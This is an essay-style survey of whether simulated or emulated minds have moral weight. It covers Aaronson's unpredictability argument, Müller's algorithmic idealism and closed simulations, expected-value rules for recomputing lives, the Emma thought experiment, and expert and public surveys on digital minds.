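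## Whether a predictable or closed simulation lacks moral weight: Aaronson and Müller, from 2013

Even if repeats count for less, Alice's first run keeps its full value. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the physicist Markus Müller have each given a reason why even a first run might count for little or nothing. Aaronson questions whether a run counts if outsiders can copy and predict the being in it. Müller's theory implies that a closed simulation only displays a life that would have gone the same way with the machine off.

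### Aaronson on prediction and copying

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks how well an outside agent could ever predict a person's behavior without destroying that person. He allows the predictor any technology consistent with the laws of physics. He calls a system free if it is unpredictable in the sense economists call Knightian, meaning that nobody could reliably calculate even the odds of what it will do. A radioactive atom is not free in this sense, because physicists can calculate the odds of its decay even though nobody can foresee when it will happen.

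Human brains might meet this condition if people's choices depend on details of the universe's initial state that nobody can discover. Chaotic processes could amplify those details until they affect what a person does. Quantum mechanics might prevent anyone from learning the details, because the No-Cloning Theorem rules out a machine that can perfectly copy every unknown quantum state. This doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson doesn't think it is one.

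Alice fails the condition because her operator can copy her program to another machine, return it to an earlier state, and know what will happen in a rerun. Connecting the program to a radioactive source would make Alice's life harder to predict but would not make her free, since the operator could still calculate the odds.

Aaronson tends to think that free will requires unpredictability, though he doesn't equate the two. He finds it hard to see why anyone would still credit a woman with free will if a machine could predict all her choices and she could check its predictions afterwards. In a 2014 talk on whether a quantum computer could have subjective experience, he extended the idea to consciousness. He suggested that a being others can copy, rewind and perfectly predict may lack what makes people conscious or makes them matter morally.

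The idea is attractive partly because copying minds raises so many puzzles. A mountaineer might back herself up before a dangerous climb, return unharmed, and find the backup an expensive nuisance. Aaronson asks whether deleting it would be murder, suicide or neither. Such questions would not arise if minds couldn't be copied, but he warns that this is no evidence that they can't be, since what philosophers would prefer has no bearing on what is possible.

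Aaronson also sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of her. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it predicts that the player will leave unopened a second box containing a thousand dollars. The player could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so Aaronson infers that a reliable predictor would have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation would be another copy of her.

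If he is right, an operator who predicts Alice in detail has already run her. But "operational" sameness only means that two systems give the same answers, and they can do that through different calculations, as Aguirre's djinn showed.

Aaronson describes the essay as an exercise in model-building and says he remains sceptical of the view it explores. He claims only that the view is not obviously much crazier than the alternatives and that evidence could refute it. He would consider it refuted if brains turned out to be as predictable as ordinary computers with random-number generators.

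### Predictable pain

Unpredictability seems to have little to do with how bad a pain is. A man who touches a hot stove is about as predictable as people ever are. He will pull his hand away and cry out, and nobody thinks the burn hurts him less because we could predict this.

Copying and rewinding matter more when the harm is death. Killing someone who has a recent backup might deprive him of only a few hours. But restoring someone to an earlier state does not undo pain he has already felt, as with John Smith.

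A defender of the talk's suggestion can answer that the man at the stove is unpredictable in other ways, and that a fully predictable being would not feel the burn at all. This answer is consistent, but it requires a reason to connect feeling with unpredictability. Aaronson doesn't try to give one in the 2013 essay, where he tries to avoid the mystery of consciousness.

Predictability also comes in degrees. Suppose neuroscientists learned to give accurate odds for a person's choices one second ahead, then a minute, then a year. It is hard to believe that the person would matter less with each improvement. If a machine could eventually do this for everybody, almost everyone would conclude that unpredictability was never what made people matter, rather than that nobody matters. This suggests that they do not base moral standing on unpredictability now.

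### Müller's first-person chances

Müller starts from the question "What will I see next?" Physicists usually answer it by describing the world and working out what an observer in it will see. This works for someone who sends a photon at a half-silvered mirror, but less well for a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him. The patient could know every physical fact about the scan and the computer and still wonder whether he will wake up in the simulation. Asking the simulated patient afterwards won't settle the question, because he will say yes either way.

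In *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, Müller (2017) proposes that the chances of an observer's next experience are fundamental and that we derive the physical world from them, rather than the other way around. He develops the mathematics in *Law without law* (2019) and gives a less technical account in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025).

1. Take everything that an observer contains at one moment, including memories and perceptions she isn't aware of, and write it as a string $x$ of zeros and ones.
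2. Assume that she will be in another state next, whose string is one bit longer, and that $x$ alone determines the chances.
3. To find the chances, imagine a universal computer running a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. A program of $\ell$ bits then has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs are more likely than long ones.
4. Let $M(x)$ be the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with $x$. Leaving aside a technical correction, the chance that the next bit is $b$ is

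$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

This is called algorithmic probability. Suppose, to simplify, that only two programs produce $x$. One has 10 bits and continues with a 1, and the other has 13 bits and continues with a 0. The chance that the observer gets a 1 next is

$$\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-10} + 2^{-13}} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

Müller means this as an objective chance, not the observer's opinion. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it can't form expectations.

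Since short programs tend to extend the patterns in their output, an observer who has seen a regularity for long enough will probably keep seeing it. After $n$ ones in a row, the chance of a zero shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Müller proves a more general result about any process $\mu$ that a computer could generate, with or without randomness. If the shortest program that generates $\mu$ has length $K(\mu)$, then with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the chances of what the observer sees next will approach those given by $\mu$. She will then seem to live in a world with simple laws and a simple beginning, and she can call $\mu$ her external world. Being hit by a brick will hurt her just as much, although on this theory neither the brick nor her location is fundamental.

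### Probabilistic zombies

So far the theory describes one observer. Suppose this observer, Abby, watches another, Bambi. The laws of Abby's world give the chance that Abby will see Bambi watch the sun rise tomorrow. But Bambi's own chance of seeing the sunrise depends only on Bambi's state, and nothing guarantees in advance that the two chances agree. If they differ greatly, Müller calls Bambi a probabilistic zombie for Abby.

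This shouldn't happen with ordinary adults. Müller proves that the two sets of chances converge as Bambi accumulates observations, provided that Bambi survives and never forgets anything. A complex brain contains enough evidence of Abby's world for its own chances to follow that world's laws. A very simple observer does not. If $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces Bambi's state, and $K(P_{\text{3rd}})$ is the length needed to describe Abby's laws and Bambi's place among them, Bambi is a zombie when

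$$K(x) \ll K(P_{\text{3rd}}).$$

Müller supports this condition with a plausibility argument, not a full proof.

The word "zombie" misleadingly suggests a body with no experience, and in *Algorithmic idealism* Müller replaces it with "probabilistic changeling", after the creature that people in medieval Europe feared a demon might leave in place of a baby. His example is Charlie, who lives in a simulated world that has run undisturbed on someone's desk. The owner then places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside Charlie's house. Charlie's state at that moment is the same as it would have been without the rabbit, so her own chances of what she experiences next are also the same, and she will probably go on living in a world with no rabbit. The startled figure on the screen is now a changeling. Müller adds that anyone who thought Charlie was conscious has no reason to doubt that the changeling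 is too.

### Closed and open simulations

Müller applies the theory to a guinea pig who is also called Alice. In a simulation, she is happily eating cabbage, but the program will soon put her through a painful medical procedure. He holds that what matters for her is her own chance of suffering, $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is her present state and $y$ stands for the bits that lead to pain. He considers it acceptable to run the program in either of two situations:

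- Her own chance of suffering is close to zero, although the simulation shows her in pain. She is then a probabilistic zombie.
- Her own chance of suffering is high, but would be just as high if nobody ran the simulation.

Müller argues that a closed simulation always falls into one of two cases. While the simulated Alice is still very simple, she is a zombie. Once she is complex enough, her own chances match what the simulation shows, but the simulation doesn't cause the match. Her chances depend on which short programs produce her state, and the program for her world is short whether or not anybody runs it. Random bits don't change the argument, provided they carry no information from outside.

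Müller concludes that running a closed simulation of torture, or stopping one, is ethically unproblematic. He compares it to watching a documentary about a war, which does nothing to the soldiers in it. In *Algorithmic idealism*, he writes that a closed simulation is "more of a 'movie' than a 'zoo'", since destroying a film doesn't change its characters' story the way destroying a zoo can kill its animals. If Charlie's owner had left out the rabbit and only switched off the computer, Charlie would have kept experiencing her world. Müller grants that switching it off alters her chances very slightly, because a world in which someone simulates hers is one of the many possible sources of her experiences.

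This means that the value of the human Alice's life, whether +10 or −10, gives the operator no reason to start the simulation or to refrain. Recomputing her life, playing it back or predicting it in detail should make no difference either, as long as nothing from outside enters her world.

In an open simulation, information flows in from outside, as when programmers keep adjusting it or the operator talks to Alice. Over time, her states accumulate traces of the operator's world, so the shortest program that explains them has to include both that world and the simulation. The operator's choices are then part of the process that determines the chances of what happens to Alice, and torturing her is a real wrong. Müller thinks a flesh-and-blood guinea pig is a special case of an open simulation, since other guinea pigs plainly affect what happens to her. He advises against talking to simulated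 beings, but says that anyone who does should be nice to them.

He expects a gradual transition between open and closed simulations, and thinks a little intervention may still leave a simulation harmless. This gradual transition makes the moral distinction hard to apply. An operator would presumably gain little influence over Alice from one kind word and much more from thirty years of daily conversation, but the theory gives no usable way to measure the cases in between.

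The program's origin may also matter. Müller's argument relies on Alice's world having a short description of its own. A scan of a real woman's brain contains a lifetime of evidence about the world outside the computer. The shortest explanation of an emulation that starts from this scan would presumably include that outside world, even if nobody touches the program again. Kent's Alice, who continues her life as an emulation, might therefore count as open from the start. The permission would apply most clearly to people who evolve inside a world that begins with a few simple rules.

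### Dust

The idea that a simulated life doesn't depend on the computer is older than Müller's theory. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man runs a simulation of himself and has the computer calculate its states out of order and in scattered places. The simulated man notices nothing odd, and comes to believe that a mind's states need no machine to connect them, because events scattered through space and time like dust already contain every pattern of such states. If he is right, a simulated world could continue after someone switched off the computer. Müller notes the resemblance to his own view.

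Under the dust theory, the order and causes of the states do not matter, so playbacks, and even waterfalls, must count as experiences. Müller's states are mathematical patterns, so he does not need to find them in waterfalls.

He also addresses a problem that the dust theory leaves open. If every possible pattern occurs somewhere, then Alice's present state occurs in sequences that continue sensibly and in vastly more that become nonsense. Under the dust theory, she has no reason to expect a sensible one. On Müller's theory, the sensible sequences are more likely because shorter programs produce them. He allows readers to picture this as many worlds, with Alice's next experience drawn at random from those that fit what she has seen so far, although his postulates don't require those worlds to exist.

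If every life exists already, starting a program cannot add one. The same follows from Regehr's suggestion that simulations are only views of worlds that mathematics describes. Müller extends the point to birth. On his theory, parents make it possible to share a world with a conscious being who would have existed anyway. He therefore questions the argument that humanity should colonise the galaxy to bring more happy lives into existence, which assumes that only one of the possible worlds is real.

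### A permission to torture

These views seem to imply that an operator could fill a warehouse with closed simulations of people in agony, design every detail of their suffering, and wrong nobody as long as she never spoke to them. Bostrom rejected Unification because it implied that nobody could add to the pain in an infinite universe, and many people will find the warehouse an equally good reason to reject Müller's theory. Müller could reply that our ordinary moral reactions come from dealing with open systems, where cruelty does have victims. But that reply helps only if we already have strong grounds for accepting his theory.

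The comparison with a documentary doesn't provide such grounds. The soldiers suffered in the war before anyone watched the film, and a playback of Alice's life might be similar. But in her first run, the computer is still calculating her states. Calling this a mere display assumes that her suffering doesn't depend on the calculation, which is what critics deny.

The theory also makes rescue difficult. Suppose the operator of a closed simulation sees Alice in agony and adds a doctor to her world. By the reasoning about the pink rabbit, the doctor doesn't change Alice's own chances, so she will probably go on suffering with no doctor while a changeling gets the relief. If the operator instead adds a torturer to a happy world, Alice will probably carry on happily while a changeling is in agony. Müller allows that changelings can be conscious, so showing that the original Alice is unharmed is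 not enough. This also weakens his first condition for an acceptable simulation, because somebody may be in pain even when the simulated figure is a zombie. Müller would have to reply that the changeling's experiences, like Alice's, exist whatever the operator does.

That defence may also excuse ordinary harm. For any two states $x$ and $y$, the value of $P(y \mid x)$ is a fixed mathematical fact, which nobody can change by starting a program or by hitting a person. Müller responds by treating people's actions as free for practical purposes and asking what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If Abby hits Bambi, she belongs to the process that best explains Bambi's states, so a different choice would have meant a different process. An operator who merely starts Alice's program does not belong to the process that explains Alice's states. A critic can answer that the process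 in which Abby hits Bambi and the one in which she doesn't both exist mathematically, whatever Abby chooses. If this excuses the operator, it is unclear why it doesn't also excuse Abby.

One can accept Müller's account of chances and still reject his moral conclusion. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, declines to draw a moral conclusion. In an August 2026 revision, he argues that a law giving the probability that one state will follow another does not assign welfare, rights or moral status to anyone. Deciding whether ending a simulation is harmless requires further premises about consciousness, identity and who counts as a moral patient. Müller supplies one such premise when he assumes that Alice's own chances are what matters for her, although he also insists that the theory does not directly address consciousness.

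The theory's foundations are also in dispute. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world, trace their disagreement to whether the theory is coherent and whether it solves the puzzles about observers that motivate it, and they leave readers to decide.

The mathematics is also incomplete, because the exact theorems apply only to the version in which an observer's string always grows, so she never forgets anything. Müller regards this as a defect and is working on a version that allows forgetting. Until he has one, the theorem that connects a simulated person's own chances to what the simulation shows does not cover anyone who forgets things, as we do.

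## Deciding whether to run a simulation under uncertainty: proposals from 2014 to 2026

An operator with Alice's starting state on disk has to decide whether to run it before these disputes are settled, and leaving the machine off is also a choice. She could follow a cautious rule that doesn't depend on who is right, or she could weight each theory by how likely she thinks it is and choose the option that scores best overall.

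### Treating the emulation like the original

Scientists will probably emulate mouse brains before human ones, and nobody knows whether an emulated mouse would feel anything. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, he writes, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is just as cruel (quoted in Live Science, *Uploading the Mind*).

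His practical reason for wanting a default is that people who build simulations find it easy to think that a simulation can't feel anything, and once they have decided that something doesn't matter, they find it painful to change their minds. He also recommends precautions, such as blocking an emulated animal's pain receptors, which a programmer could do perfectly. But the animal might still suffer in ways that don't depend on those receptors, such as feeling terror.

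The analogy with real animals fails for copies. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of its software still exist, and whether repeatedly deleting copies respects its dignity. No living mouse has gone through the same minute twice, so our treatment of mice can't show whether a second identical pinch is as bad as the first.

### Five simulated people and one human

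Chalmers is more confident than Sandberg. He thinks a simulated brain would be conscious like the original, so he gives simulated people the same moral status as ordinary humans and concludes that it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human. He asks anyone who finds it absurd to let a human die for the sake of computer processes to imagine that we are the ones in a simulation. Few of us would think it acceptable for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of themselves. He uses the same thought experiment against the idea that people in brief simulations count for less.

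The five people in this example are presumably different. If they were five identical runs of Alice, someone who accepts equal moral status but thinks that repeats add nothing would count one life on each side.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers says that if simulated beings are conscious like us, nobody should indiscriminately create them and turn them off. An operator who reliably foresees a life worth +10 and intends to let it finish is hardly acting indiscriminately, so this warning doesn't rule out starting the run, though it gives her no reason to start it either.

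*Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, a reply to Chalmers's book, argues that if our world is simulated, everything bad in it would seem to reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. Our makers, if we have any, might plead that they didn't know how things would turn out, but Alice's operator could not say that about the −10 run, because its outcome was known in advance.

### A thousand recomputations

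Suppose the operator has already run Alice's −10 life once, and someone asks her to recompute it 1,000 times. Her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 that each recomputation counts in full and 0.4 that it adds nothing. The expected value is

$$0.6 \times (1{,}000 \times -10) + 0.4 \times 0 = -6{,}000.$$

That is as bad as creating 600 different people with lives worth −10. If Alice's life is worth +10, the result depends on what the operator thinks about creating happy people. On the total view, the same calculation gives +6,000. On the asymmetry, the fact that a life would be good is no reason to create it, so every term is zero.

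| 1,000 recomputations | Life worth −10 | Life worth +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | −6,000 | +6,000 |
| The asymmetry | −6,000 | 0 |

The value of zero depends on the assumption that each recomputation creates a new person. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person in another place. If a recomputation gives more life to the Alice who has already lived, running it may be a way of making a person happy, which defenders of the asymmetry favour. They could reply that Alice's first run is over and she isn't waiting for anything. But a dead woman isn't waiting for anything either, and many of them would presumably see a reason to revive her if she would enjoy another forty years.

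Other doubts change the expected value in the same way. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a program like Alice's is conscious, the −6,000 becomes −3,000. Setting that doubt aside, suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that loading stored states produces an experience. Each playback then has a $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ chance of adding suffering that counts, so 1,000 playbacks of the −10 life have an expected value of −600.

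A detailed prediction gives an odd result. Suppose that nobody has run Alice yet, and that the operator is 80% sure that calculating Alice's whole life in advance would make her live it. The prediction then has an expected value of $0.8 \times -10 = -8$. If the operator goes on to start the official first run, that run's expected value is

$$0.2 \times (-10) + 0.8 \times 0.6 \times (-10) = -6.8.$$

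Running the simulation without the prediction would have come to −10, while predicting and then running comes to −14.8. An operator who considers only the next step will miss this added harm, because starting the run looks less bad once some of the harm may already have happened. She should count the prediction as part of the decision before she makes the prediction.

### When one theory decides everything

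Expected value can give a theory enormous influence even when the operator thinks it is almost certainly false. Suppose her credence that recomputations count is only 0.01, but there are a million of them. The expected value of the −10 life is then

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times (-10) = -100{,}000.$$

If $p$ is a decision-maker's credence that each recomputation of an experience counts morally, and $N$ is the number of recomputations, their expected value is $pN$ times the value of one run. A large enough $N$ will therefore make up for any $p$ above zero. The theory that repeats add nothing can't offset this, because it assigns them a value of zero however large $N$ becomes.

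The argument applies equally to happy lives. With the same credence of 0.01, the total view gives a million recomputations of the +10 life an expected value of +100,000. Someone who is 90% confident in the asymmetry and 10% confident in the total view still gets +10,000. She therefore seems to have a strong reason to recompute Alice's happy life a million times, based on two theories she rejects.

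Shulman and Bostrom explain why the numbers could become large in practice. Software is easy to copy, and a simulated person may need far fewer resources than a human. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving them the energy when it is scarce. Their minds might also run thousands of times faster than ours. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal can improve them as much. Designers could give simulated people pleasures as intense as the worst torments. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiaries for beings that get so much well-being from resources. They warn that ignoring these beings' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively respecting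 those interests could be a disaster for humanity.

A defender of expected value can argue that large harms matter even when they are unlikely. An engineer who thinks a dam above a city has a 1% chance of bursting shouldn't ignore that risk. This is a good reply, but the engineer can check the concrete and look up how often similar dams have failed, while the operator has no record of how often moral theories turn out to be true. She may be unable to say whether her credence is 0.01 or 0.0001, a difference that changes the expected harm a hundredfold.

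She could limit how much a disputed theory can change the expected value. Suppose recomputations can subtract at most 1,000. With a credence of 0.6, each one subtracts 6, so she reaches the limit at the 167th. She could then recompute Alice's misery a million more times without lowering the expected value further, so a limit that prevents absurd conclusions about happiness also permits almost unlimited misery.

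Another way to control large numbers is to give the theories an equal voice. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar method for comparing the preferences of different agents, and object that it could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. For theories, the method might work as follows. Suppose the 1,000 recomputations of the −10 life would also produce medical knowledge worth 500 to other people. If recomputations count in full, running them is worth −9,500 overall. If they add nothing, it is worth +500. The operator rescales both differences to 1, so that her credences alone decide:

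$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times (+1) = -0.2.$$

She should therefore refrain. But if her credence that recomputations count had been 0.49, the sum would have been +0.02 and she should have gone ahead, even if the knowledge had been worth only 1. The method stops large numbers from deciding everything by ignoring their size, and it is hard to see why a slim majority of her credence should permit a thousand miserable lives for almost no benefit.

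For bad lives, the objection has little force when the operator has nothing to gain, because leaving the machine off then leaves nobody worse off, even if repeats add nothing. The theories conflict only when the recomputations would benefit someone else. For good lives, however, an operator who fills warehouses with simulations of a happy Alice uses electricity and hardware that existing people could use, so acting on an unlikely theory can deprive them of a lot.

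### Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) reaches a cautious conclusion without adding up any numbers. It discusses alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values. In its story, set in 2080, a company creates an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers test her values in virtual situations. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again.

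They also return her to whichever earlier state makes her most productive. For office work, she does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. For research, she can make copies of herself that exist just long enough to solve part of a problem. In one stage, she experiences about ten million years in just under two calendar years.

Bradley and Saad describe ten ways such treatment could wrong Emma. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems like her, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim ethical alignment is impossible. They follow one individual because they think the wrongs are easier to see in her case than in a population of digital minds treated as a statistic.

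Most of Emma's experiences are not replays, even though the engineers keep restoring the same saved state. She may wake from the same nap a million times, but she gets different work each time, so her experiences soon diverge. The company can't use Unification to excuse what happens after they diverge. Someone who discounts lives that are merely similar could still discount a million dull mornings in an office, which is a reason to be wary of discounting lives for similarity.

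Waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who prefers to calculate expected value. Suppose the 1,000 recomputations of Alice's −10 life would produce knowledge worth 7,000. If the operator acts now, the expected value is $7{,}000 - 6{,}000 = 1{,}000$, so she should run them. If she could first find out whether recomputations count, she would cancel the project in the 60% of cases where they do and gain 7,000 in the rest. The expected value would then be $0.4 \times 7{,}000 = 2{,}800$, so she should wait unless the delay reduces this value by more than 1,800. But philosophers may never settle the question, in which case waiting for an answer means giving up the project.

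### Caution and calculation compared

Sandberg's assumption is about what an emulation can feel, so it doesn't cover every decision Alice's operator might face. The natural extension is to treat any run that might contain suffering as if it does. The table compares this rule with expected value, using the credences above and assuming Alice can be conscious.

| Decision about the −10 life | Expected value | Cautious rule |
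|---|---|---|
| Start a first run | −10 | Refrain |
| Recompute it | −6 each time | Refrain, as with a first run |
| Play it back | −0.6 each time | Refrain, if the rule covers recordings |
| Stop it early | Stop if the rest is likely to be bad on balance | Pause it and keep the saved state |

The approaches differ most over playbacks. An operator who weighs the possible harm against the benefit might play back Alice's life once for a benefit worth 1, but not a million times for the same benefit. A strict cautious rule forbids even one playback. It also seems to forbid playing back the encrypted recordings of John Smith, and perhaps any file that somebody could interpret as a mind in pain.

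A threshold would make the rule less strict. The operator might refrain from anything with at least a 5% chance of adding suffering. That would rule out playbacks at 6%, but if she lowered her estimate to 4%, she could play back Alice's agony a billion times, at an expected value of −400 million. A rule based only on the probability of harm also needs a limit on the amount of harm.

Stopping early is difficult for a cautious operator because Alice may suffer if the simulation continues, but the operator may be killing someone if she stops it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that death might be bad in itself, and not only because of the good years a person loses. If so, a thousand one-year lives would contain a hundred times as much of that harm as ten lives of a hundred years. The operator can postpone the decision by pausing Alice and saving her state, and Alice won't notice the gap, but a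 pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from death.

An operator who decides by expected value has to estimate how good or bad the rest of the simulated life will be. Suppose the rest of Alice's life has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −15. The expected value of continuing is $7 - 4.5 = +2.5$, and because Alice already exists, a defender of the asymmetry can accept this as a reason to continue. If the run repeats an earlier computation, the expected value falls to +1.5, since there is a 40% chance that the repeat adds nothing. It seems wrong to treat the second Alice's future as less important because somebody has already lived it. A cautious operator would give her the same protection as the first.

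One operator's caution also does not affect what others do with the same file. Chomanski, a philosopher who writes about the vulnerability of emulated people and animals, sees institutions as part of the solution.

### Forecasts of digital minds

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people what they expected from digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 65% that someone will create one by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first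 digital minds to come from machine learning.

The survey then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. How long would it take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans? The median answers were short:

| Equivalent number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind |
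|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 2 |
| 1 billion | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 10 |

Some participants expected much slower growth. Leaving out those who answered "never", the average for a trillion humans was almost 500 years.

Participants also disagreed about whether these minds would fare well. They forecast the minds' collective welfare ten years after the first one is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median forecast was 5, and the average was 4.4. About 20% of those who answered expected collective welfare to be negative. Optimists suggested that designers might build minds to be happy, and pessimists mentioned mistreatment, dull work and suffering during training.

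Someone who accepts the asymmetry, the view that good lives can't make up for other people's bad ones, needs more than a net figure. Caviola and Saad themselves note that the total can be positive even if there are catastrophes for digital minds.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, because most participants had some connection to communities that take the subject seriously, such as effective altruism and LessWrong. The survey also left out minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human. Most importantly for the question of repeats, it didn't specify how to tell one digital mind from another, partly because they couldn't find a suitable criterion. Welfare capacity equal to that of a billion humans might therefore belong to a billion different minds or to a billion identical runs of one mind.

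Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead defines digital minds by observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. He counts them mainly by the roles they fill, so one model that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people could count as a hundred minds.

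In Shiller's median forecast, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal assistants and computer-game characters. But unlikely scenarios with huge populations dominate the expected number of minds. For example, if there is a 90% chance of 100 million minds and a 10% chance of 100 billion, the expected number is about 10 billion, a hundred times the more likely figure. Shiller thinks that participants in simulations are one of the main groups in such scenarios. Simulated people like Alice could therefore be rare in the most likely future and still make up much of the expected total.

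### What the public believes

Many people doubt that a machine could feel anything. Caviola and Saad report a 2025 survey by Ladak and Caviola in which about 25% of respondents thought AI systems could ever have real feelings, 44% thought it impossible and 31% were unsure. In another survey, by Anthis and colleagues, 38% thought AI sentience possible and 24% thought it impossible. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "real feelings" sounds more demanding than "sentience".

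Ladak and Caviola also asked people to imagine that all relevant experts were certain that whole-brain emulations and other very humanlike systems have subjective experience. Most respondents still doubted that these systems would have much of it. These answers suggest that even a scientific consensus might not persuade the public to protect Alice.

These questions concern whether a machine can feel, and someone could answer yes to all of them without having a view about identical copies. The closest thing to a poll on copies is the discussion under Wei Dai's post, where most commenters seemed to share his preference for keeping one copy of the world for certain. They were forum readers who chose to comment on a philosophical puzzle, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

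Chalmers has polled audiences on a related choice: whether to let a runaway trolley kill one conscious human or divert it to kill five humanlike beings with no consciousness. Most people would divert it. His polls were informal, but they suggest that people who would run Alice's −10 life without hesitation may care about suffering as much as anyone but not believe that she can suffer.
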